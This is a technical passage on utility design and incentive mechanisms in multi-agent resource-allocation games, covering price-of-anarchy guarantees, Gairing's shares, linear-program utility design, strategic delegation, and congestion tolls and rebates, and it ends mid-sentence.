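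A designer therefore has to choose which property to give up. If the agents are parts of one machine, budget balance has no practical value, and marginal contributions take less computation. If the agents receive real money, the welfare lost through budget balance may be smaller than the subsidy needed to avoid that loss. For resources A and B, using Shapley values loses 1 unit of welfare, while using marginal contributions requires a subsidy of 4.

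### Utilities that depend on a state

Marden and Wierman show that designers can avoid both the heavy computation that Shapley values require and the instability of the optimum by letting utilities depend on a *state* as well as on the agents' current actions. The state is extra information that the system carries from one round to the next.

A simple example is a record of the order in which agents arrived at each resource. Suppose each user receives the welfare it added on arrival, and moves up in the order if someone ahead of it leaves. The shares always add up to the welfare, and each agent needs only two welfare values to calculate its share. On the large resource, the first agent gets 1 and any later agent gets nothing. If the agent without an alternative is there first, the other takes the small resource and stays. The optimum is now an equilibrium with a balanced budget, which no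 rule based only on the current users could guarantee.

Under this solution, the state makes the optimum stable but does not remove the bad equilibrium. If the agent that has an alternative arrives first, it gets 1 and has no reason to leave. The other agent gets nothing and has nowhere else to go, so the group's welfare stays at 1 instead of 1.4. An agent's income can therefore depend on which agent arrives first.

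In a general *state-based game*, the agents choose actions a in a state x, and each receives a utility uᵢ(x, a) that depends on both. A fixed formula then determines the next state from x and a. The agents consider only the current round when they choose. A state and a set of actions form a *recurrent state equilibrium* if, when the agents keep repeating those actions, the system eventually returns to that state and no agent can gain by changing its action there or in any state that follows.

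Li and Marden, in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, use states to solve a different locality problem. Each agent chooses a number, and the designer wants to minimise a function of all the numbers, but each agent can communicate only with its neighbours in a network. The function must be smooth and convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

In their design, every agent keeps an estimate of every agent's number, including its own. If there are three agents and one chooses 0.2, that agent starts with an estimate of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for its own number, and the other two start with estimates of zero for it. The agents pass parts of these estimates to their neighbours, so the total stays at 0.6 while the individual estimates can move towards 0.2. If the agent later raises its number by 0.1, it adds 0.3 to its own estimate, so the total remains three times the true number.

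Each agent tries to minimise the sum of two terms:

the cost calculated from its own and its neighbours' estimates + α × the squared differences between its estimates and theirs.

The weight α can be any positive number, but it affects how fast the agents settle. Li and Marden prove that this design produces a state-based potential game, and that in every recurrent state equilibrium all the estimates are correct and the agents' numbers are optimal. The theorem requires a connected network that meets at least one further condition, such as having an odd number of agents or two agents with different numbers of neighbours.

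Unlike the record of arrivals, this design leaves no bad equilibria, but it needs much more memory and communication. A thousand agents would together keep a million estimates and exchange messages about all of them. Each agent also has to know the formula for the common cost.

The harvesting game meets the conditions, so ten agents could use this method to reach a total take of exactly ½. They would have little reason to, because each can already calculate the total from the value of a unit, 1 − T. The method is more useful where an agent's choices affect others that it cannot observe. It also assumes that agents pass on their estimates as instructed, and the quantities they minimise are not shares of any real revenue or cost. It is therefore better suited to machines programmed by a single designer than to agents that have to divide a bill.

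## Choosing utilities that limit the worst equilibrium

When each agent's utility is its marginal contribution to welfare, the optimum is an equilibrium, but the agents may settle at a worse one. Suppose resources r1 and r2 are each worth 1 and r3 is worth nothing. Agent 1 can use r1 or r2, and agent 2 can use r1 or r3. As in the camera example, a resource counts only once even if both agents use it. Welfare is highest, at 2, when agent 1 uses r2 and agent 2 uses r1.

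If agent 1 is on r1 and agent 2 is on r3 instead, welfare is only 1. Agent 1 contributes 1 and would contribute the same on r2. Agent 2 contributes nothing and would still contribute nothing if it joined agent 1 on r1. Neither can gain by moving alone, so this is an equilibrium with half of the best welfare. Such an equilibrium can also exist without ties. If r2 is worth 0.99 and r3 is worth 0.01, either agent would lose by moving alone, and they produce 1.01 instead of 1.99.

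Equal sharing removes the bad equilibrium. Agent 2 would get 0.5 on r1, so it moves there. That halves agent 1's share, so agent 1 moves to r2, where it earns 1. The agents reach the optimum from any starting point. However, equal sharing does badly in other games, such as the one with resources worth 1 and 0.4.

Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, give a version of this example in which a second user adds value, so that two users of a resource produce √2 times as much as one, and r3 is worth √2 − 1. With marginal-contribution utilities, the agents can get stuck at 71% of the optimum, while equal sharing guarantees about 77% in all games with resources of this kind. Some learning rules steer agents towards the best equilibrium, but the time they need is either unknown or grows exponentially with the size of the game, so a designer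 who cannot wait that long needs a guarantee that covers every equilibrium.

### A guarantee of one half

Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible welfare in a large family of games, now called *valid utility games*. In these games, using more resources never lowers welfare, and an additional resource never adds more welfare when more resources are already in use. Each agent's utility is at least its marginal contribution to welfare, and the utilities add up to no more than the total welfare.

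The proof, which *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players* (2018) repeats for teams that search boxes, imagines that the agents carry out two plans at once. Let a be an equilibrium and o the optimum. Carrying out both plans produces at least W(o). Because of diminishing returns, agent i's part of the optimal plan adds no more on top of a than agent i would contribute by switching to it alone. That contribution is at most the utility it would get from switching, which at an equilibrium is at most the utility it already has. Therefore

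W(o) ≤ W(a) + U₁(a) + … + Uₙ(a) ≤ 2W(a).

Games in which each resource counts only once are called *coverage games*. In these games, equal shares and marginal contributions both meet Vetta's conditions, so both guarantee at least half the optimal welfare. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) point out in *Multiagent Coverage Problems* that giving every agent the whole welfare as its utility guarantees no more than half, even though it requires far more information.

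The harvesting game shows why welfare must not fall as use increases. An agent that takes xᵢ earns xᵢ(1 − T), where T is the total take. These payoffs add up to the welfare and are never below the marginal contributions, yet ten agents obtain only 33% of the best welfare at equilibrium. The proof fails at its first step because two harvesting plans carried out together can produce less welfare than either alone. Marginal contributions already make every equilibrium of this game optimal, so no other design can improve its worst equilibrium.

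### Gairing's shares

Martin Gairing showed in 2009 that a designer can guarantee more than one half in coverage games. Let f(j) be the fraction of a resource's value that each of its j users receives. The table compares his shares with those of the two familiar rules for games with up to ten agents.

| Users of the resource | Marginal contribution | Equal share | Gairing's share | Total paid out under Gairing's rule |
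|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.418 | 84% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.254 | 76% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.180 | 72% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.065 | 65% |
| **Guaranteed share of the best welfare** | 50% | 53% | 63% | |

Two kinds of bad equilibrium explain these numbers. One is a longer version of the r1, r2, r3 example. Suppose r3 is worth exactly f(2), the least that keeps agent 2 away from r1. A third agent can use r3 or a resource worth f(2)², a fourth can use that resource or one worth f(2)³, and so on. Nobody gains by moving, although r2 is unused. As the chain grows, the agents' welfare as a share of the best possible falls towards 1/(2 − f(2)), which is 50% if a second user gets nothing and 67% if it gets half.

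The other kind of bad equilibrium is a crowd, as in the earlier example where ten agents all ended up on one resource. Suppose each of j agents can use either a common resource worth 1 or its own private resource worth f(j). They can all stay on the common resource, although welfare would be 1 + (j − 1)·f(j) if all but one of them left. Larger shares for additional users therefore help against chains but make crowds worse.

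Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that these cases and their combinations are the worst that can happen. If shares never increase with the number of users, and at most k agents can use the same resource, the price of anarchy is

1/(1 + χ),

where χ is the largest of the numbers j·f(j) − f(j + 1), for j from 1 to k − 1, and (k − 1)·f(k).

Gairing's rule makes all these numbers equal. Starting from f(1) = 1, each share then follows from the one before:

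f(j + 1) = j·f(j) − χ.

With many agents, χ is 1/(e − 1), or about 0.582, where e ≈ 2.718 is Euler's number. The second share is 1 − 0.582 = 0.418, and the third is 2 × 0.418 − 0.582 = 0.254. If χ were any smaller, the shares would eventually start to grow with the number of users, and large crowds would become very inefficient. The guarantee is 1/(1 + χ) = 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

No centralised polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more for coverage problems unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. Agents that know only their own options and the number of users on each can therefore match the best such algorithm's worst-case guarantee if they reach an equilibrium, though finding one can be difficult.

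The improvement depends on giving up budget balance. Two users of a resource together receive 84% of its value, and the total falls towards 58% as the number of users grows. If the utilities are real payments, somebody has to keep the remainder or return it in a way that doesn't change the agents' incentives.

### Why the usual method of proof misses this improvement

Vetta's argument has the form of a *smoothness* proof, a method that Tim Roughgarden later made general. It requires two numbers, λ and μ, such that for any two combinations of actions a and a′,

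U₁(a₁′, a₋₁) + … + Uₙ(aₙ′, a₋ₙ) ≥ λW(a′) − μW(a).

If a is an equilibrium and a′ the optimum, the left side is at most the sum of the agents' current utilities. If that sum is at most W(a), then W(a) is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best welfare. Vetta's proof has λ = μ = 1.

In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) show that such bounds are too pessimistic when the utilities add up to less than the welfare. The last step of the proof replaces the sum of utilities with the whole welfare, so any welfare that the agents do not receive weakens the bound. For example, halving all utilities leaves every equilibrium unchanged but halves λ and μ, so a proven guarantee of 1/2 falls to 1/3.

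Lowering utilities can therefore never improve a smoothness bound, and the budget-balanced rule always has the best bound. In coverage games, that rule is equal sharing, with a bound of one half. A designer who relied on smoothness would conclude that equal sharing was best and miss the 13 percentage points that Gairing's rule adds.

### Computing the exact guarantee

Paccagnan and colleagues replaced smoothness with a calculation that gives the exact price of anarchy. In their games, each agent chooses a set of resources from a list of permitted sets. A resource r with j users produces welfare vᵣ·w(j), and each user earns vᵣ·f(j). The value vᵣ may differ between resources, but w and f are the same for all of them. In coverage games, w(j) = 1 for one or more users.

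The designer knows w and the maximum number of agents, n, but must choose f(1), …, f(n) without knowing the resources, their values or the agents' options. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every game that might arise. All of these are congestion games, so each has a pure equilibrium.

There are infinitely many such games, but the price of anarchy depends only on welfare at the worst equilibrium and at the optimum, so it is enough to study games in which each agent chooses between its action at that equilibrium and its action at the optimum. Multiplying all resource values by the same number doesn't change the price of anarchy, so the calculation can set welfare at the equilibrium to 1.

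Only three numbers about each resource then matter: p agents use it only at the equilibrium, q agents use it only at the optimum, and s agents use it at both. Let θ(p, q, s) be the total value of all resources with these numbers. The program looks for the values of θ, all zero or more, that give the highest welfare at the optimum,

the sum of θ(p, q, s) × w(q + s),

while the welfare at the equilibrium, the sum of θ(p, q, s) × w(p + s), stays at 1.

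The equilibrium must also be stable. Paccagnan and colleagues add up the conditions for all n agents to get a single one:

the sum of θ(p, q, s) × [p·f(p + s) − q·f(p + s + 1)] ≥ 0.

On each resource, each of p agents would give up a share of f(p + s) by switching to the optimum. Each of the q agents that would join, if it moved alone, would be one of p + s + 1 users. The price of anarchy is 1/M, where M is the highest optimal welfare that meets these conditions.

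In the opening example, one agent uses r1 only at the equilibrium and the other uses it only at the optimum, so r1 adds f(1) − f(2) to the stability condition. Agent 1 uses r2 only at the optimum, so r2 subtracts f(1). The total is −f(2), so the condition holds only if f(2) = 0, meaning a second user gets nothing.

Paccagnan and colleagues prove that adding the conditions together does not make the result too pessimistic, even though one agent's loss from switching could offset another's gain in the sum. For any solution of the program, there is a game in which the agents exchange roles across several copies of the resources. Each agent then has the same average incentive, and none gains by switching.

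### Choosing the best utility

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value in which the constraints and the unknowns exchange places. Here the dual looks for the smallest M such that, for all p, q and s,

w(q + s) + p·f(p + s) − q·f(p + s + 1) ≤ M·w(p + s).

These constraints are linear in the shares f, so the designer can treat the shares as unknowns too. The same linear program then finds both the best shares and the guarantee, 1/M.

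Many of the program's constraints are redundant, and 2n² + 1 of them are enough for n agents. With ten agents, the program has 201 constraints and 11 unknowns (the ten shares and M). Neither number depends on how many resources there are or how many options each agent has. In earlier methods based on smoothness, the programs grew exponentially with both the number of agents and the number of options.

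For a coverage game with two agents, we can solve the program by hand. With f(1) = 1, the constraints that matter are

2 − f(2) ≤ M and 1 + f(2) ≤ M.

The first comes from resources like r1, which one agent uses at the equilibrium and the other at the optimum. The second comes from resources that both agents use at the equilibrium but only one uses at the optimum. The best compromise is f(2) = ½, which gives M = 1.5 and a guarantee of two thirds. Equal sharing is therefore the best rule for two agents, and Gairing's smaller shares do better only in larger groups.

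The method also covers resources that suffer from overuse, such as the radio channels of the transmitter game. A channel delivers 4 units to a single user but only 1 unit to each of two users, so w(2) is ½. The second constraint becomes 1 + f(2) ≤ M/2, and the best choice is f(2) = 0, which guarantees 50%. The original payoffs, where f(2) is ¼, and marginal contributions, where f(2) is −½, both guarantee only 40%.

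But the rule with the best guarantee is a poor choice for the transmitter game. If a shared channel is worth nothing to either user, a transmitter neither gains nor loses by spreading out, so all four outcomes are equilibria, including the one with half the best welfare. With marginal contributions, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. The guarantee covers every game the designer might face, so a designer who knows the actual game can sometimes do better with another rule.

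### Results for vehicles and data caches

Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, tested optimised utilities on a problem in which vehicles choose targets. The welfare of a target is its value times the probability that at least one vehicle succeeds against it. They generated 100,000 random problems with ten vehicles and eleven targets. Each vehicle could choose between two random targets and succeeded with probability 0.8. The problems were small enough that they could find the worst equilibrium and the optimum by checking every combination of choices.

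| Utility | Guaranteed share of the best welfare | Lowest share in 100,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Equal share | 56.8% | 74.4% |
| Optimised | 68.8% | 80.2% |

The optimised utility also did better outside the most extreme cases. For any level of efficiency up to 95%, fewer problems fell below that level with the optimised utility than with either of the other two. This was not certain in advance, because the linear program optimises only for the worst case. All three utilities did much better than their guarantees, partly because the random problems had a restricted structure.

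A second test used data caches for mobile networks, which store popular films or songs near the people who request them. Paccagnan and Marden placed 100 caches and 1,000 items at random on an 800-by-800 grid. Each cache could store five of the items in demand within 200 cells. Only a few items were very popular. Storing an item in a second cache did not increase welfare.

Earlier work on this problem had proposed equal sharing, which guarantees 50% of the best welfare, compared with 63.2% for Gairing's rule. In 100,000 random cases for each of several popularity patterns, Gairing's rule served more requests than equal sharing, both on average and in the worst cases. In the pattern studied most closely, the caches took turns choosing their best items and settled after at most 11 rounds, averaging 5.6 under equal sharing and 5.4 under Gairing's rule.

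The optimum was too hard to compute at this size, so the researchers compared the results with the total number of requests. This understates the efficiency of both rules. The caches can hold at most 500 different items, and in the same pattern the 500 most popular items account for about 79% of all requests, so even a perfect arrangement could not score higher.

### Diminishing returns, increasing returns and costs

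The linear program needs to know the welfare function w. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, found a guarantee for all welfare functions with diminishing returns. It depends on the *curvature* c, which measures how much less the last of n users adds than the first:

c = 1 − [w(n) − w(n − 1)]/w(1).

The best utilities guarantee 1 − c/e of the optimum, where c is the fraction by which the last user's contribution falls short of the first's. In coverage games, the last user adds nothing, so c is 1 and the guarantee is again 63.2%. If the last user still adds half as much as the first, the guarantee rises to 81.6%. The best centralised algorithms that run in polynomial time have the same guarantees. A designer who knows only that returns diminish can use a single formula for every resource and still guarantee 63.2%. In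 the vehicle problem, this formula came close to the best possible guarantee, although it wasn't designed for that problem.

Utility design can do much less when returns increase. Suppose a resource with j users produces j², and ten agents each work alone on separate resources, producing 10 in total. They would produce 100 if they all worked on one common resource, but the first agent to move there would again be alone and earn no more than before, however the rule rewards larger groups. Paccagnan and Marden prove that the best possible guarantee for n agents is n/w(n), where w(n) is what they produce together on one resource. In this example, the guarantee is 10%. If an agent working alone produces nothing, as in a task that needs three agents, the guarantee is zero.

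*Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) derives linear programs of the same kind for problems where agents minimise costs. In one case, 20 agents use resources whose total cost is the square of the number of users, as on a road where each driver's delay rises in proportion to traffic. Compared with agents given optimised costs, the worst-case total delay, relative to the lowest possible, is 1.24 times as high when agents minimise their own delay and 1.49 times as high when they minimise their marginal contribution to the total delay. Agents that minimise their own delay can cause up to 2.5 times the lowest possible total delay in such networks, so optimised costs reduce the worst case to about 2.0 times. Drivers with their own destinations would need tolls to give them these incentives.

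### The price of a better worst case

Gairing's rule removes bad equilibria by rewarding agents for using resources that others already cover, but the same reward can draw agents away from the optimum. In the earlier example, two agents can each use a resource worth 1 or one worth 0.4. Under Gairing's shares for large groups, an agent alone on the small resource would raise its utility from 0.4 to 0.418 by joining the other agent on the large one. Both therefore end up on the large resource, as they did with equal shares, whereas marginal contributions would have kept them on separate resources.

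Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that every rule of this local kind involves such a trade-off. The price of stability in coverage games is the lowest value of

1/(1 + (j − 1)·f(j))

for any possible number of users j. This is the efficiency of the crowd described earlier, where staying together becomes the only equilibrium if each private resource is worth slightly less than f(j). The price of stability is 1 only if additional users get nothing, which is the marginal-contribution rule, and the price of anarchy is then one half.

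For example, a designer who wants a price of anarchy of 60% needs χ to be at most 1/0.6 − 1 = 0.667. The second user's share must then be at least 1 − 0.667 = 0.333, while later users' shares can be zero. This limits the price of stability to 1/1.333, or 75%. The same calculation for other targets gives the following limits.

| Guarantee for the worst equilibrium | Highest possible guarantee for the best equilibrium |
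|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 55% | 85% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 62% | 72% |
| 63% | 68% |
| 63.2% | 63.2% |

The guarantee for the best equilibrium falls fastest as the guarantee for the worst nears its maximum. Raising the worst-equilibrium guarantee from 60% to 63.2% lowers the best-equilibrium guarantee by about 12 percentage points. This trade-off is reasonable if the designer cannot influence which equilibrium the agents reach, but bad if a slow learning rule can lead them to the best one.

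Giving agents more information can remove the trade-off. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent compare the values of two resources. The first is the most valuable resource among the agent's own options that no other agent is using. The second is the most valuable unused resource that a chain of moves could bring into use, in which the agent takes another agent's place, that agent takes a third one's place, and so on. If the first resource is at least as valuable as the second, the agent's utility is its marginal contribution. Otherwise, its utility is its share under Gairing's rule.

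At the bad equilibrium of the opening example, agent 2's only unused option is the worthless r3, but it could bring r2 into use by taking agent 1's place. It therefore applies Gairing's shares and moves to r1 for 0.418. Agent 1 has the valuable unused resource r2 among its own options, so it applies marginal contributions and moves there. Both agents then use marginal contributions and stay where they are. This design has a price of stability of 1 and a price of anarchy of 1 − 1/e. However, the chains can run through the entire system, so agents may need information about resources far beyond their own options.

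*Optimal Utility Design of Greedy Algorithms in Resource Allocation Games* (2022) finds another trade-off in coverage games, between the price of anarchy and the efficiency that agents reach after one round of moves. The rule with the best guarantee at equilibrium may therefore be the wrong one for agents that have to act before reaching equilibrium.

### When agents cannot see one another

These guarantees assume that an agent can count the users of every resource it might choose. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025) extends the linear programs to agents that observe only some of the others. Agents that observe, and are observed by, the same agents form a class, and the program finds separate shares for each class. In numerical tests on problems with diminishing returns, utilities designed for full information remained close to the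 best possible after some or all agents lost contact.

However, the best possible guarantee may itself be lower. Singh and Brown (2026) proved in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* that a single missing link limits it to one half in coverage games. A variant of the opening example shows why. Suppose agent 2 can use only r1, while agent 1 can use r1 or r2 but cannot see agent 2. Both resources are worth 1, so they look the same to agent 1 under any rule, and it may stay on r1 and leave r2 unused.

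When some agents can't see others, Gairing's rule loses its advantage in the worst case. Singh and Brown show that marginal contributions guarantee one half, the best possible figure, as long as at least one agent in every pair can see the other. When returns increase, missing information about other agents doesn't lower the guarantee, because agents can achieve the best possible figure by valuing each resource as if they were alone on it.

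These results apply only to games that have a pure equilibrium, and missing links between agents can leave a game without one. Suppose three agents choose between two resources of equal value, and agent 1 sees only agent 2, agent 2 sees only agent 3, and agent 3 sees only agent 1. If each agent's utility is its marginal contribution, each wants to use a different resource from the agent it sees. Three agents cannot all do this with two resources, so at least one always has a reason to switch, even though one agent in every pair can see the other.

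## Charges and payments for agents that answer to different owners

When agents have different owners, each owner decides what their agent maximises and may have good reason to refuse a utility function designed to serve the common good.

### A game between the owners

Suppose two owners each send an agent into the harvesting game, where an agent that takes xᵢ earns xᵢ(1 − T) and T is the total take. Each owner can tell its agent to maximise either the agent's own payoff or that payoff plus the common welfare. The table shows what the owners earn at equilibrium, with owner 1 first.

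| | Owner 2: own payoff | Owner 2: own payoff plus welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1: own payoff** | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.160, 0.080 |
| **Owner 1: own payoff plus welfare** | 0.080, 0.160 | 0.122, 0.122 |

When only one agent is public-spirited, it cuts its take to 0.2 and the selfish agent raises its take to 0.4. An owner therefore earns more with a selfish agent, both when the other agent is public-spirited (0.160 instead of 0.122) and when it is selfish (0.111 instead of 0.080). The choice of utility function is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both owners choose selfish agents and earn 0.111, although each would earn 0.122 if both agents were public-spirited.

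Economists call this *strategic delegation*. John Vickers showed in 1985 that a firm's owners can earn more profit by telling their manager to pursue something other than profit, because this changes how rival firms respond. Owners in the harvesting game can gain in the same way by making their agents greedier than themselves. If owner 1 tells its agent that a unit is worth 1.25 − T instead of 1 − T, the agent takes 0.5, the other agent cuts its harvest to 0.25, and owner 1 earns 0.125 instead of 0.111. When both owners can exaggerate, they settle on 1.2 − T, so each agent takes 0.4 and each owner earns only 0.08. Welfare is then 64% of the optimum, compared with 89% when both agents are selfish but have accurate information.

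*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who let learning programs bid or trade for them. In one of its examples, rescaled here, two firms' agents repeatedly choose how much to produce, and each firm tells its agent what production costs. The true cost is 1/2, and each firm gains by understating it. But when both do so, they settle on reporting 2/5, and each firm's profit falls from 1/36 to 1/50.

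The result depends on which costs owners can enter. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that honest settings are stable in their two-firm model if production costs nothing and the agents accept only costs of zero or more. Harvesting costs nothing in our game, so a platform could prevent the exaggeration by rejecting negative costs. That would bring welfare back to only 89% of the best possible level.

Misleading one's own agent doesn't always do harm. In another of their examples, one player has an action that is better for it whatever the other does, but it would gain even more by committing to a different action. A false setting works like such a commitment, and both players are better off than with honest settings.

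Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish failures of control, in which an agent does not do what its owner wants, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents do badly together. They prove that even under perfect control, where every agent shares its owner's preferences and pursues them flawlessly, the only equilibrium can leave the owners arbitrarily far below the best outcome.

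A version of their example has two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coast road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. Both take the motorway and get 3 each, for a total of 6, whereas one car on each road would give a total of 8. If the passengers' preferences match their cars', neither passenger can gain by reprogramming their own car, so the payoffs have to change to improve the outcome.

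### Charges and rebates

A charge changes what a selfish agent maximises without asking the agent to care about anyone else. The standard design goes back to Pigou, who proposed in 1920 that people should pay for the harm they do to others. Suppose every job on a resource with load λ has a delay of d(λ), so the total delay is λ × d(λ). Adding a little more load raises this total, per extra job, by

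d(λ) + λ × d′(λ),

where d′ is the slope of the delay. The user already bears d(λ), the delay of its own job. The *marginal-cost charge* is the remaining part, the load times the slope. With this charge, a user that compares two resources makes the same comparison as a planner would. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) restates the classic result that if each user is a negligible part of the load, every equilibrium under this charge minimises the total cost.

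For a server that completes μ jobs per unit of time, the delay is 1/(μ − λ), so the charge is λ/(μ − λ)². In the earlier example with servers of speed 4 and 1 and a load of 3, many small users send every job to the fast server, and the mean delay is 1. The optimum has a mean delay of 0.83, and the table shows the charges that sustain it.

| | Fast server | Slow server |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per unit of time | 2.67 | 0.33 |
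| Delay | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Charge | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Delay plus charge | 2.25 | 2.25 |

If the charges are measured in the same units as delay, users now bear 2.25 per job in delay and charges combined, compared with 1 before. The system is faster, but every user is worse off unless the operator returns the money. The charges bring in about 1.42 per job. If the operator pays this back equally on all jobs, whichever server they used, users bear 0.83 per job and every user is better off than before.

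Research on optimal taxes usually leaves the tax out of the social cost, because somebody can still spend the money. That is reasonable for measuring efficiency, but an "optimal" tax may then be one that all the users would vote against. Customers who can take their jobs elsewhere will care what happens to the revenue.

When the number of jobs is fixed, only the difference between the two charges affects where users send them. The operator could charge 0.083 for each job on the fast server and pay users 0.667 for each job on the slow one. Delay plus net charge would then be 0.83 for every job. Eight of every nine jobs use the fast server, and their charges exactly cover the payment for the ninth, which waits twice as long.

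The level of the charge also matters when users decide how much to use, as in the harvesting game. With ten agents, a charge of 0.45 per unit equals the loss an extra unit causes the other nine, so it brings the total take down to ½. Each agent then harvests 0.025, pays 0.0225 and keeps 0.0025, which is less than the 0.0083 it earned with no charge.

Suppose the operator returns the revenue in equal shares. Each agent gets back one tenth of whatever it pays, which weakens the incentive, so the operator has to set a higher charge. For n agents and a charge p, the net gain from an extra unit is

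1 − T − xᵢ − p + p/n.

At the optimum, T = ½ and xᵢ = 1/(2n), and the gain is zero when p = ½, whatever the number of agents. Ten agents then keep 0.025 each, three times what they earned without the charge. The budget balances, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to take the same amount, whereas with marginal-contribution utilities any division of the total of ½ was an equilibrium.

The rebate also removes the owners' reason to exaggerate. When another agent takes one more unit, an agent's own units lose 1/(2n) in value, but its share of the revenue rises by the same amount. It therefore gains nothing by inducing the other agents to take less. With two agents, an owner who overstates the value of a unit by b while the other is honest earns 0.125 − 2b²/9, which is highest when b is zero. The loss and gain cancel exactly only because the agents are identical. The operator must also be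 able to measure each agent's use, know how quickly value falls as use rises, and collect the money.

Operators often know less than this about their users. *Incentive Mechanisms to Prevent Efficiency Loss of Non-Profit Utilities* (Barreto, Mojica-Nava and Quijano, 2019) studies an electricity cooperative that charges its members the average cost of supply. Members who anticipate their effect on the price can together consume up to twice the optimal amount. Overuse in the harvesting game approaches the same limit as the number of agents grows, with the total take rising from ½ towards 1.

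Barreto and colleagues adapt the Clarke pivot mechanism, in which each participant pays for the effect of its presence on everyone else. In the harvesting game, an agent would pay xᵢ times what the others take, so its income after the charge would equal its marginal contribution. Members of the cooperative report only how much power they want, not how much they value it, and each needs to know only the total demand. One version of the mechanism runs a budget deficit and another runs a surplus. In both, members are better off taking part than staying out.

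### A penalty on fast servers

Marginal-cost charges depend on the load, so the operator has to know or measure it. Kishor and Niyogi propose a simpler scheme for servers, based only on their speeds. Each user minimises its mean delay as before, but multiplies the delay on server j by 1 + σⱼ, where

σⱼ = β × (speed of server j)/(speed of the slowest server).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier is 1 + 4β for a server of speed 4 and 1 + β for a server of speed 1. The next table gives the mean delay at equilibrium, excluding the penalty.

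| β | Many small users | Two equal users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For many small users, β = 0.5 happens to reproduce the marginal-cost charges of 1.5 and 0.75 and restores the optimum. The same setting makes the outcome worse for two large users, because they already account for much of the delay they cause. A very strong penalty sends so many jobs to the slow server that small users lose everything they had gained, and two large users have a delay 19% longer than with no penalty.

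Kishor and Niyogi prove that, for users of equal size, the penalty moves load from faster servers to slower ones and never reduces the number of servers in use. They don't claim that this always lowers the total delay, but they give a sufficient condition, which is that every server's load moves the same fraction θ of the way from the old equilibrium to the optimum. Because the total delay on a server rises ever more steeply with its load, this shift removes at least a fraction θ of the excess delay.

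With two servers, the condition only requires β to be small enough that the loads don't overshoot the optimum. With more servers, it is much harder to satisfy because a single β has to move all the loads in proportion. Kishor and Niyogi give no guarantee for users of different sizes and leave the choice of β to future work. An operator could start with a small β and raise it only while the measured delay keeps falling.

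### Taxes when every user counts

Marginal-cost charges work perfectly when each user is negligible, but a network may have only a few dozen large users. If x drivers use a road and each has a delay of ℓ(x), the corresponding toll per driver is

(x − 1) × [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)],

which is the delay that one driver adds for the other x − 1. Delay plus toll then equals the driver's marginal contribution to total delay, so the optimum is an equilibrium. As with marginal-contribution utilities, however, there may be worse equilibria.

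*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which tolls raise two drivers' total delay at the worst equilibrium from 2 to 6. These numbers arise if the delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it, and each driver can either take their own direct road to the destination or detour over two empty roads and then use the other driver's direct road.

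Suppose both drivers take their detours. Each is alone on three roads and has a delay of 3. Without tolls, either driver would return to its own direct road, because sharing it with the other driver would give a delay of only 2. With the toll, the delay plus the toll on the shared road is 2 + 1 = 3, so neither driver gains by returning. The toll discourages each driver from returning to a road that the other should not be using.

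Paccagnan and colleagues computed exact worst cases for networks where delay is a polynomial in the number of drivers. The table gives the total delay at the worst equilibrium as a multiple of the lowest possible total delay. A local toll depends only on the delay formula of its own road, while a global toll can also depend on the rest of the network and the drivers' destinations.

| Highest power in the delay formula | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed local toll | Best local toll | Global toll |
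|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.10 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.55 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.45 | 52 |

In every row, the marginal-cost toll has a worse guarantee than no toll. Each figure is for the worst possible network with that number of drivers. If the network stays fixed while the traffic is divided among more and more drivers, marginal-cost tolls become optimal. They therefore suit a city's commuters better than a handful of firms that share a few data links.

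The best local tolls come from linear programs like those for optimised utilities. The programs have to be solved only once for each power of the traffic x, because the toll for a sum of terms is the sum of their tolls. An engineer can store the results and combine them for each new road. A fixed toll, which doesn't change with traffic, is simpler and performs almost as well when delays rise gently. For a road with delay ax² + bx + c, the best fixed toll is 3a. Local tolls also remain valid when drivers change their destinations or the network gains a road, whereas global tolls must be recomputed.

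Paccagnan and Gairing (2021) show in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* that influencing selfish agents through taxes instead of giving them orders loses no efficiency in the worst case. Finding the lowest total cost is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing a total below a certain multiple of it. Well-designed taxes keep the total within that multiple at every equilibrium, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better result, even with full control of the agents, unless P = NP.

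To find the factor for a cost formula ℓ, suppose the number of users P on a resource varies randomly around a mean of x, following a Poisson distribution. The factor is the highest value, over whole numbers x, of
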